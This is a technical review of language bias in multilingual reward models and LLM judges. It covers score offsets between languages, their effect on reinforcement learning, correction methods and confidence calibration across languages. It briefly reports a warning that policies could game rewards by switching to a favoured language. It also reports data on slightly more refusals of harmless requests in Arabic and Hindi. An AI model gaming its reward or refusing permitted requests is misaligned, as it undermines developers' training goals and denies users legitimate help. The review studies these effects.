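With d = 1 and b = 0.5, the two accuracies are 82% and 62%. Without the offset, both would be 73%, so the difference between them reveals the offset.

A different group, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), ran this test on seven LLM judges in *Fairness or Fluency?*. They used 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, paired the correct option with a wrong one, and told the judges to ignore the language. When the question was in English, the judges usually favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in another language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured the language of the question.

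Part of the preference reflects the probability the judge assigns to each answer, a rough measure of fluency. The more improbable an answer was relative to its rival, the less the judge preferred it, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. For M-Prometheus, adding information about the languages improved predictions of its preferences most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. Unlike most of the tests described so far, this one includes Swahili and Yoruba.

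Zhang and colleagues, who built the cultural benchmark CARB, found a similar preference in some reward models. They took 100 questions in each of ten languages, translated the answers into all ten, and had the models score each version as a reply to the original prompt. The best model on CARB gave fairly consistent scores when the prompt was in Chinese, while the next two tended to favour English answers.

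English therefore scored lowest when the prompt and answer were translated together, but had an advantage when it competed with another language. The experiments used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Even so, developers can't safely assume that an offset measured with the prompt and answer in the same language will apply when the languages differ.

### When an offset affects reinforcement learning

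In reinforcement learning, the offset's effect depends on whether the answers to one prompt are all in the same language. If they are, GRPO removes the offset by subtracting the group's mean reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage, which determines how strongly training favours an answer.

Suppose four of eight equally good answers are in Hindi and four are in English, and the Hindi ones score 0.5 higher. The group mean lies halfway between the two scores and the standard deviation is 0.25, so each Hindi answer has an advantage of +1 and each English answer −1. An offset of 0.05 would produce the same advantages, because the standard deviation they are divided by would also be ten times smaller. If answer quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, an offset of 0.5 makes the average Hindi advantage about 0.49 higher than the English one, instead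 of 2.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective, given earlier, shows how far this could go. If only the answers in one language get an extra reward of b, and they are otherwise as good as the rest, then

new odds of that language = old odds × e^(b/β)

With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 148. A policy that initially used the favoured language for 1% of its answers would end up using it for 60%. Training normally stops well before the exact solution, but it still moves the policy towards the favoured language unless the reward includes a language check, as WALAR's does.

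Zhou and colleagues warn in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that policies could learn to raise their rewards by switching languages. They did not test this, because they translated the prompt along with the answer. A policy can change only its answer, so a test would need to compare the scores of answers in different languages to the same prompt. Any difference between those scores would also affect which answers are chosen in best-of-n sampling and when labelling new preference pairs.

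DPO avoids this problem when both answers in a pair are in the same language. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues argue that an English-trained reward model is sufficient for such pairs because DPO needs only the order of the answers within each language. When they mixed languages within pairs, they found that English was not always chosen over the other language.

### Subtracting each language's average

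The simplest correction is to measure each language's offset and subtract it from every score in that language. Zhou and colleagues estimated the offset as the language's average score minus the average over all languages. Subtracting it has the same effect as giving each language its own threshold. The table shows the reward models' gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates before and after this correction.

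| Category | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Hard chat | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

The gap shrank by 60.9% on average across the 16 combinations of model and category. The paper also reports a 100% reduction in the variation between language averages, which the correction guarantees by construction. The researchers appear to have estimated the offsets from the same scores they then corrected, so the correction would probably work less well on new answers.

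Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in spread. If English scores are more spread out than Persian ones, a single threshold can accept different shares of the two even when their averages match. Dividing scores by each language's standard deviation would help with this, but not with items that score unusually high or low in a particular language, which account for 18.8% of the remaining variation. With only 100 items per language, some of the gap between the extreme languages is probably due to chance.

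The correction also requires the same content in every language. If a developer instead used the policy's own answers and the policy wrote worse Swahili than English, the Swahili average would be lower because the answers were worse, and subtracting the difference would hide that weakness. Per-language thresholds depend on identifying the language of each text, and language identification is sometimes wrong.

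### Removing differences between judges

Mahmood and colleagues found that the judges' offsets also differ from one another. Six judges scored the same software projects from 0 to 100, with instructions in eight languages. GPT-4o's scores were on average 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, the order changed significantly between languages, which Mahmood and colleagues call rank reversal. Because all the judges scored the same work, the top-ranked judge is only the one that gave the highest scores, though the paper describes the differences between judges as differences in skill.

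Their repair, double centering, needs no human labels. For each judge and language, it estimates how far the judge's average score departs from what one would expect given how generous the judge is overall and how all the judges score that language:

departure = average for this judge and language − average for the judge − average for the language + overall average

They then subtract the departure from the judge's scores in that language. Here is an example with two judges:

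| Judge | English | Swahili | English, corrected | Swahili, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| B | 66 | 66 | 71 | 61 |

Judge A averages 70 and judge B 66. The English average is 73, the Swahili average is 63, and the overall average is 68. Judge A's departure in English is 80 − 70 − 73 + 68 = 5. Before the correction, A scores higher than B in English and lower in Swahili. Afterwards, A scores 4 points higher in both.

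Both judges still score Swahili 10 points lower than English. Double centering cannot show whether the Swahili answers deserve the lower scores, because it leaves any difference that all the judges share. This limitation is serious because *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found that most scorers favour some of the same languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and recommend combining the method with human judgments.

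They report that the judges' order became more consistent across languages on tasks not used to estimate the correction, with the rank correlation rising from 0.650 to 0.902. This shows that the departures are stable from task to task. But the method is designed to make the order the same in every language, so greater consistency doesn't mean the scores are more accurate.

Mahmood and colleagues also compared the preferences of a panel of five judges with the M-RewardBench labels in seven languages. Each judge graded both answers in a pair, and the panel preferred the answer with the higher average grade. The correction raised agreement with the labels from 68.7% to 76.6% on 700 pairs. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence that the method is useful.

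This result is hard to explain because the correction cannot change the panel's average. By the formula above, the five judges' departures add up to zero in each language, so subtracting them leaves the average the same. In the two-judge example, the English average is 73 before and after. The panel should therefore still make the same choices. One possible explanation involves ties, which counted as disagreement with the label. Tiny rounding errors in the correction could turn an exact tie into a preference, and the gain is only about 55 pairs. Without such an explanation, the improvement is weak evidence for double centering.

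### Calibrating rewards for answers in several languages

Some methods mix languages on purpose, because a model may answer a question correctly in one language and not in another. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Japanese question asking which city has Ferragamo's main store. The policy answered Rome in Japanese and English, but Florence, the correct answer, in French. The paper's method, LRPO, has the policy answer each question in several languages and compares the answers within one GRPO group. A router learns which languages tend to earn high rewards for each topic and region.

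The reward is the similarity in meaning between the policy's answer and a reference answer, as measured by a multilingual language model. This similarity depends on the languages too. Even exact translations score higher for some language pairs than for others, so the raw reward could favour an answer merely for its language. Guo and colleagues correct for this in three steps:

1. Translate 30 reference answers for each pair of languages.
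2. Measure the average similarity between the originals and their translations. This shows what equivalent answers typically score in that pair of languages.
3. During training, lower the reward for pairs whose average is above the overall average, and raise it for those below.

As a formula:

reward = similarity − λ × (average for this language pair − overall average)

The factor λ sets the strength of the correction. Guo and colleagues call this correction calibration, but it adjusts the level of the scores, not how well confidence matches accuracy. An answer in a language other than the one requested gets a reward of zero.

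In one example, a Korean question asks for a summary of a self-help book, and the reference answer is also in Korean. A Korean answer has a similarity of 0.937 and a Chinese answer 0.934. The correction subtracts 0.032 from the Korean score and 0.008 from the Chinese one, leaving 0.905 and 0.926, so the Chinese answer now scores higher. Small differences like these matter because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of these two answers, the correction would change the Korean answer's advantage from +1 to −1.

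Guo and colleagues also tried replacing each similarity with its rank among the scores for that language pair, which can correct differences in spread as well as in level. This did about as well as subtracting the average (31.9 against 32.2 points on five benchmarks). With either version, if the translation model does poorly in some language, its translations will look less similar to the originals, and the correction will raise the reward for every answer in that language.

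LRPO's overall results are positive but modest. The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | LRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.6 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.9 |

LRPO's gain over GRPO is clear only for Qwen, and much of it depends on a short round of training on example answers that taught the policy to reply in a requested language. Without that round, LRPO scored 30.44 and GRPO 30.42. Guo and colleagues do not report results for LRPO without the reward correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributes.

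## Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

A reward model that ranks Swahili answers less accurately than English ones does less damage if its confidence is also lower in Swahili, because developers can then discard the low-confidence pairs before training or have a person review them. No published study seems to have measured whether reward models' confidence falls with their accuracy across languages. The closest evidence comes from models that choose among fixed options. Outside English, their confidence falls only about half as much as their accuracy.

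### From a score gap to a probability

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1.5 means 82% confidence that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. If the preference pairs used to check these probabilities always list the chosen answer first, the first answer wins every time and every bin has an accuracy of 100%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore enters each pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped, so an 82% prediction that came true also counts as an 18% prediction that did not.

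These reward models give a range for each score, often by training several small scoring layers on top of one language model and measuring how much their scores differ. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, each give or take 0.4. The gap between them is plausibly between 0.7 and 2.3, so the probability that the first answer is preferred is between 67% and 91%. The researchers found that a model's size and its starting point affected the results most. They think most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

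*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the reward model's single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. A wide distribution signals doubt, which a single score cannot do. But the formula counts a tie as a win for neither answer. If two answers each have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, each wins only 25% of the time, so these probabilities need a rule for ties before they can be compared with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The researchers also trained some models on labels of good, normal or bad, to tie the ratings to absolute quality. This changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by at most 0.7 points, so any benefit would have to appear in the absolute values of the scores.

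M-RewardBench, from Gureja and colleagues, could supply the missing measurement without any new data:

1. Score both answers in each pair, in English and in the 23 translations.
2. Fit one temperature on the English pairs, because many reward models and all grading judges have no natural probability scale.
3. Convert each score gap to a confidence with that temperature, and count the pair as right if the chosen answer scored higher.
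4. For each language, compute the ECE, the average confidence minus the accuracy, and the AUROC.

The reward model URM ranks 64.0% of the Hebrew pairs correctly, so its average confidence in Hebrew should also be about 64%. With roughly 2,870 pairs per language, ten equal bins would hold about 287 pairs each, and the accuracy in each bin would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Mahmood and colleagues sampled 100 items per language from the benchmark, which would be too few because each bin would hold only 10 items and the standard error would be 14 points. They also used only the sign of each gap between average grades, not its size.

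Wrong labels can make a reward model look more over-confident than it is. Even after filtering, Hindi speakers agreed with 94.2% of the labels they checked, so a perfect and fully confident reward model would look about six points over-confident in Hindi.

Existing results hint at what such a test would find. Son and colleagues saw smaller score gaps between good and bad answers in languages with less data, so confidence does fall, but it may not fall far enough. The reward models that Ghosal and colleagues tested in Bodo did little better than chance, so a calibrated model would have gaps close to zero. Yet one of them scored the harmful answer about hotwiring cars 1.19 points above the safe one, which under Bradley–Terry is 77% confidence in the wrong answer. A single pair of answers can't show whether such overconfidence is common.

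### Decision models in 14 languages

The best available substitute is a study of decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question, such as which tool to call or whether a request is harmful. An application acts on the answer if its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains or refers the case elsewhere. A reward model does something similar when it compares two responses, although a decision model's questions have known correct answers.

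In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested 25 of the 27 highest-ranked open models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters. Each answered 36,920 questions in 14 languages, covering knowledge, reasoning, reading, tool use, safety and other areas. To compare languages, Du and colleagues used only 1,880 English questions and their 23,746 counterparts in other languages.

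Each model's threshold was the lowest at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and the same threshold was then applied to the other languages. The table gives averages over the 25 models for most of the languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |
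| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | 93.3% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| All 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Confidence fell by less than accuracy in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, and the average difference between the two drops was too small to distinguish from zero only in Malay. In English, the models' average confidence was only 0.4 points above their accuracy, and even the five models that were under-confident in English shifted towards over-confidence in other languages.

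An application that tolerates 5% errors among accepted English answers would therefore get 10% in Tamil, and its logs would not show the difference. The threshold filters out some of the extra errors, since it accepts 80% of the Tamil answers and 85% of the English ones. When Du and colleagues set the threshold on half the questions and tested it on the other half, they got almost the same result (94.9% in English and 92.5% in the other languages).

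How well confidence keeps up depends on the task:

| Kind of question | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | −1.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Safety | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Inference and sentiment | −5.8 | −2.2 |
| Knowledge | −6.5 | −3.3 |

Over-confidence grew most on safety in Swahili, by 11.6 points. Much of that increase comes from one toxicity test, on which the models' accuracy was only 56.6% in English and 37 points lower in Swahili. Accuracy barely changed on identifying a text's topic but fell by almost ten points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scoring an assistant's answer is probably more like judging toxicity or inference, since a reward model has to notice what an answer implies and whether it could do harm. Performance also fell least on reasoning in M-RewardBench, so developers have most reason to check confidence on safety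 questions and open-ended chat.

### Confidence on the wrong scale and in the wrong order

A model's confidence scores can be too high or too low overall, or they can stop being lower for wrong answers than for right ones. When there are two options, as with a reward model, temperature scaling can correct only the first problem.

Du and colleagues fitted temperatures on 500 labelled English questions and, separately, on 500 questions in each target language. The table gives the average ECE across the 13 languages other than English.

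| Models | No rescaling | English temperature | Temperature for each language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 25 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 4 (13 models) | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8 (8 models) | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (2 models) | 4.8% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Ensembles (2 models) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The English temperature barely lowers the average ECE across all models, mostly because of the two Qwen3.5 models, for which no single temperature works. Without them, the English temperature lowers ECE from 4.0% to 3.0%, and a separate temperature for each language lowers it to 2.4%. English labels therefore provide more than half of the benefit for most models. Fifty labels in the target language are too few to help, since they leave the average at 4.1%.

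These ECE values pool all the questions in a language, so over-confidence on one task can cancel under-confidence on another. The pooled ECE for English is 5.2%, which is worse than the average of the other languages. When Du and colleagues computed ECE separately for each task and averaged the results, English had an ECE of 7.2% and Thai, the worst, had 9.8%. If a model is under-confident in English, the shift towards over-confidence in other languages can also lower its ECE there. So the comparison of confidence with accuracy and the threshold test are better evidence here than ECE.

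Confidence also becomes less reliable at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC falls from 0.889 in English to 0.867 on average, and from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil. Choosing a new threshold for each language restores the accuracy of the accepted answers, to 94.7% with 200 labels and 94.9% with 500. In Tamil, however, the application can accept only about 60% of the answers if it is to reach that accuracy.

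In round numbers, the English threshold lets through 80 of every 100 Tamil answers, of which 72 are right and 8 wrong. The stricter threshold lets through 60, of which 57 are right and 3 wrong, so it avoids five errors but loses fifteen correct answers. A developer who filters Tamil preference pairs by a reward model's confidence would face the same kind of tradeoff and end up with fewer pairs in a language that already has few.

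### What training changes

In Du and colleagues' results, language accounts for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss, and the base model for another 34%. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. One developer had published models on both Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and they lost 15.0 and 3.0 points in Tamil, respectively. Leaderboard rank was a weaker predictor. The model that did best across the 14 languages ranked 17th on the leaderboard, and its over-confidence grew by 0.1 points outside English, compared with 2.4 points for the leaderboard's top model.

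Models with the same base differ more in how well their confidence keeps up than in how much accuracy they lose, which suggests that fine-tuning affects confidence more. To test this, Du and colleagues ran 81 training jobs of their own. Most trained a small set of added weights on 24,000 questions, in English only or in several languages. Some of the results:

| Base model | Training languages | Accuracy in English | Change in 13 languages | Growth in over-confidence | Change in Tamil |
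| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 | No training | 85.4% | −2.8 points | +3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Gemma 4 | English | 86.8% | −3.5 | +2.1 | −4.6 |
| Gemma 4 | English and 13 others | 87.4% | −2.6 | +1.1 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | No training | 83.2% | −6.0 | +2.5 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | English | 86.4% | −5.3 | +0.9 | −19.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | English and 13 others | 85.7% | −4.4 | +1.0 | −14.4 |

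Before training, Gemma 4 was about equally confident in every language, even though its accuracy varied. Training brought confidence closer to accuracy but did not reduce the accuracy loss. For Qwen3.8, training on English alone reduced the growth in over-confidence from 2.5 to 0.9 points. Adding other languages did not reduce it further, but did improve Tamil accuracy.

Replacing 2,000 of the English questions with Tamil ones cut Qwen3.8's Tamil loss from 19.6 points to 13.9, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 11.9. Training all the model's weights worked no better than training the small added set. No Qwen3.8 model that Du and colleagues trained lost less than about 12 points, so a developer who needs Tamil would do better to start from another base. Du and colleagues can't fully explain why the two published Qwen3.5 models lose only 4.6 points in Tamil when their base loses 16.3. Their own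 Qwen3.5 models never lost less than 9.6.

Adding English mathematics questions to Qwen3.8's training also raised its accuracy on Tamil mathematics from 55.7% to 84.3%, though the training included no Tamil mathematics questions. But adding English questions about whether a passage is relevant to a search reduced its Tamil accuracy on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%. English accuracy changed by no more than three points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

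Instruction tuning, or training on example answers, can raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, the models became more confident but no more accurate. Tuning on one dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's average expected calibration error (ECE) across the 42 languages from 5.1% to 31.7%, and its average accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2%. The larger models changed much less. Huang and colleagues write that tuning worsened calibration in all languages, but on their other benchmark Mistral 7B's average ECE fell slightly.

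The proposed remedy is label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities by training the model towards, say, 90% for the right option, with the remaining 10% split equally among all options, including the right one. It reduced Gemma's ECE to 4.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, without additional data in Yoruba or any other language.

Du and colleagues report that over-confidence grew more outside English with smoothing (1.8 points) than without it (1.1 points). That difference is smaller than the one point they treat as noise. The two studies also measured different things. Smoothing lowers confidence in every language, which helps a model that is over-confident everywhere, but it need not lower confidence more in Yoruba than in English. Reward models could behave the same way, since the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the model widens the score gap on English pairs it already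 ranks correctly. Adding smoothing to that loss would be an easy experiment.

### Human and machine translations of the same question

Across all tests, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on human translations but by only 0.6 on translations that Du and colleagues made with a language model. On the language model's translations, confidence fell about as much as accuracy. But the two kinds of translation cover different tasks and languages, so the researchers also ran a paired test in which all 25 models answered the same questions in English, in the benchmark's own human translation and in a language model's translation.

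| Benchmark | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models did better on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Over-confidence was also usually lower with the language model's translation. On XNLI in Vietnamese, it was 8.2 points with the human translation and 2.4 with the language model's.

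Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays closer to the English wording, which makes it easier than text a person wrote. If so, tests translated by language models understate the problems users will meet. But human translators also make mistakes. A mistranslation that changes the right answer lowers a model's measured accuracy but gives no reason for its confidence to fall, so the result looks the same as over-confidence. Speakers of the languages would have to check the questions where the two versions disagree. The paired test covered only two benchmarks and one translating model.

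The finding matters for reward model tests because most of them rely on translation. MM-JudgeBench, on which GPT-5 lost only about a point in Kazakh, used Gemini 3 Pro as its translator, so it may understate the drop. It is less clear whether M-RewardBench understates or overstates it. That benchmark used Google Translate, and in Du and colleagues' data, the older machine translations that came with some benchmarks showed the largest accuracy loss (5.3 points).

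### Question answering and the middle layers

Earlier studies found the same problem in older models. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) fine-tuned two multilingual text classifiers, mBERT and XLM-R, on English data and found that their ECE was high in other languages, particularly low-resource ones such as Swahili. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) tested five models on reading comprehension after training them in English. The error rate rose from 33% in English to an average of 56% in other languages, and ECE rose from 7.3% to 18%. The paper stresses that ECE grew faster in relative terms (145% against 70%), but ECE started from a much smaller number. If all the miscalibration was over-confidence, accuracy fell by 23 points and confidence by about 12, again roughly half as much.

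In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested far more languages. They gave human-translated multiple-choice questions to models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from MMMLU, a knowledge test in 15 languages, and Belebele, which is available in 122. The table gives MMMLU results for five of the models.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
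| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Qwen3's ECE is almost the same in English and other languages, but its confidence is much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones outside English. A developer who compared only ECE would miss this difference, so it's worth assessing the scale of a model's confidence separately from its order.

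The direction of the error also varies between models. Aya is over-confident everywhere, with an average confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy of 48.8% on a separate set of MMMLU questions. Llama 3 is under-confident outside English, with an average confidence of 36.0% and an accuracy of 43.2% on the same set. Lowering confidence in every language other than English would therefore improve Aya's calibration but worsen Llama 3's.

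However, Llama's ECE of 23.1% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. In Chinese, its accuracy is 23.1%, its ECE is 41.9% and its AUROC is 0.51. Confidence that misses by 42 points on average and hardly separates right from wrong answers should give a Brier score of about 0.35 (0.18 for the uncertainty in the outcomes plus 0.42 squared), but the reported score is 0.20. Other languages show a smaller mismatch. One possible cause is an ECE calculation that gave nearly empty bins as much weight as full ones. The drop in AUROC does not depend on how ECE was calculated.

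On Belebele, languages with more web text had lower (better) Brier scores (rank correlation −0.59) and higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.66). Brier scores partly reflect accuracy, so the AUROC result is the clearer sign that confidence is less informative in low-resource languages.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for better-calibrated confidence in the models' earlier layers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one feeds the output layer that produces probabilities. The researchers connected the output layer to each earlier layer and recorded the probability it gave to the model's final answer. Calibration was best at the last layer in English but somewhat earlier in most other languages, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3. This fits the idea that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and that the last layers turn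 it into text in a way shaped by training mostly on English. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers did not train a model on a different mix of languages to see whether the pattern moved.

For each language, LACE finds the layers that are better calibrated than the last one and averages their probabilities. It requires a small labelled set for each language but no further training of the model.

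| Source of confidence, MMMLU | Llama 3, ECE | Llama 3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 23.4% | 0.64 | 15.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE, a temperature for each language | 4.3% | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.68 |

AUROC rises in Llama 3 because the earlier layers contain information about which answers are right that the last layer's probabilities lack. Rescaling those probabilities could not have raised it. In Aya, the gain comes entirely from a change of scale. The comparison in the second and fourth rows also favours LACE because it uses a separate temperature for each language, while the last layer uses one for all of them. Du and colleagues' results show that separate temperatures help the last layer too.

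The results are weaker for answers that the model writes itself. On school mathematics, LACE reduced Llama 3's ECE outside English from 38.4% to 19.3%, but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%. On short factual questions, ECE fell from 25.7% to 21.1%. In Bengali, Llama 3 solved 18% of the mathematics problems and had an ECE of 66% to 69%, so it must have been about 85% confident on average. It was far too confident here, although it had been under-confident on multiple-choice questions. One middle layer had an ECE of 1.6% in Bengali, but a layer that gave every answer a confidence of about 18% would do equally well.

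Reward models compute their scores from the last layer too. Nobody seems to have tested whether attaching the scoring layer somewhat earlier would make score gaps better calibrated in Bengali or Swahili, though this would be easy to try with open reward models.

### Predicting success before the answer exists

A separate small model can also estimate confidence from a language model's internal state. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the model's state at the end of a question to predict how often it will answer correctly. They translated 3,000 competition mathematics problems into nine languages and sampled five answers to each from eight model configurations. Accuracy varied widely by language; Qwen3 4B, for example, solved 71.6% of the problems in English, 32.2%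 in Telugu and 14.5% in Swahili.

The table shows how well the Qwen3 4B probes worked in the nine languages other than English. The mixed probe was trained on the same total number of problems as the English probe, divided among all ten languages.

| Probe | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in English | 0.729 | 12.5% |
| Trained in English, then rescaled | 0.729 | 9.9% |
| Trained on a mix of ten languages | 0.741 | 4.3% |
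| Trained in the test language | 0.758 | 3.1% |

The English probe keeps most of its ability to rank problems by difficulty, but its ECE is four times that of a probe trained in the test language. One would expect a similar result from a reward model trained on English pairs, since it also applies a linear layer to internal states. Rescaling helped only a little, probably because Paganelli and colleagues fitted one correction for all the languages together, and the English probe's errors differ from language to language. Spreading the same number of training labels over ten languages worked much better. When they used the probes to choose which model should answer, rescaling recovered only about a quarter of the gain from the ten-language training.

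Such a probe is still useless for comparing two answers to the same question, however well calibrated it is, because it gives both the same confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which an estimator gets an ECE of 1% and an AUROC of 0.83 using only the known difficulty of each question, not the answer.

The researchers then tested ten real methods on 11 language models. The study covers only English, and the "language variations" in its subtitle are different wordings. With most methods, confidence stayed stable when the researchers reworded the instructions or the answer, but it also changed very little when the answer's meaning changed. A probe that reads only the question had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6% to 8% on two of the datasets, even though its confidence did not change with the answer. Confidence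 changed more with the answer in methods that use the probabilities of the answer's words.

A calibration test for reward models avoids the worst of this, because a reward model that ignored the answers would give both answers in every pair the same score. But a model that is equally unsure about every Swahili pair could still have a low ECE, so a test of each language should also report AUROC and accuracy.

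### Confidence stated in words

An LLM judge often gives no usable probabilities, and the simplest alternative is to ask it how sure it is. Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3 rate its confidence from 1 to 9, and the ratings were less well calibrated outside English. Expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions was 26.9% in English and 41.1% in other languages, and on mathematics it was 12.8% and 23.8%. Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". On mathematics, this worked almost as well in other languages (12.6% ECE) as in English (11.0%), but on factual questions ECE was 31.7% in other languages and 19.2% in English.

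Llama 3 is a small and fairly old model, and stated confidence seems to improve with size. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods in 22 languages, including low-resource ones. The probabilities were a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer was right in smaller models, but the reverse was true in larger ones.

Alfarano and colleagues also found that the language a model reasons in matters more than the language of the question. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the gap with high-resource languages closed. They conclude that the models mostly understand these languages but have trouble writing them. The mR3 judges were also most accurate when they reasoned in English, so English reasoning could improve a judge's verdicts and its stated confidence. However, the Alfarano study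 used multiple-choice questions, and a judge of open-ended Swahili answers must assess tone and fluency as well as content.

Models sometimes fail to understand a problem, and the user may not find out. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that expressed doubt about the wording of a Swahili mathematics problem and considered several interpretations in its reasoning. Its final response confidently presented one solution without mentioning the doubt. A developer who asks a judge only for a verdict and a confidence rating could likewise miss doubts that the judge expressed in its reasoning.

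## What this means for assistants used worldwide

Users don't see a reward model's scores, but they do notice when an assistant refuses a reasonable question, helps with a harmful request, or confidently gives a wrong answer. Developers and researchers have measured how often these failures happen in different languages by testing finished assistants. Their results can't separate the reward model's influence from that of pretraining, example answers, or the instructions a developer adds to the product, so any link to the reward model is an inference.

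### Refusals in seven languages

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic reports how the model handled two sets of single requests in seven languages. The requests in one set were plainly harmful, and those in the other were harmless but touched on sensitive topics. The table shows the harmful-request results converted to failure rates, alongside those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

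| Language | Harmful requests answered unsafely, Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful requests answered unsafely, Opus 4.6 | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.40% | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.13% | 1.09% |
| Chinese | 2.66% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.39% | 0.35% |

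Opus 4.6 got almost everything right in every language. The differences between languages are small but probably real. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.07 points for the pooled refusal rate, which works out to roughly 0.2 points for a single language. The refusal rate in Arabic is 0.7 points above the rate in English.

In Arabic and Hindi, Opus 4.6 gave fewer unsafe answers than in English but refused more harmless requests. This looks more like extra caution than poorer understanding, which would tend to raise both error rates. Anthropic also interprets the refusals as a slightly different balance of caution. A language offset in the reward could cause this by shifting the point at which the model refuses without changing how it ranks requests by harm. Uneven training data could have the same effect.

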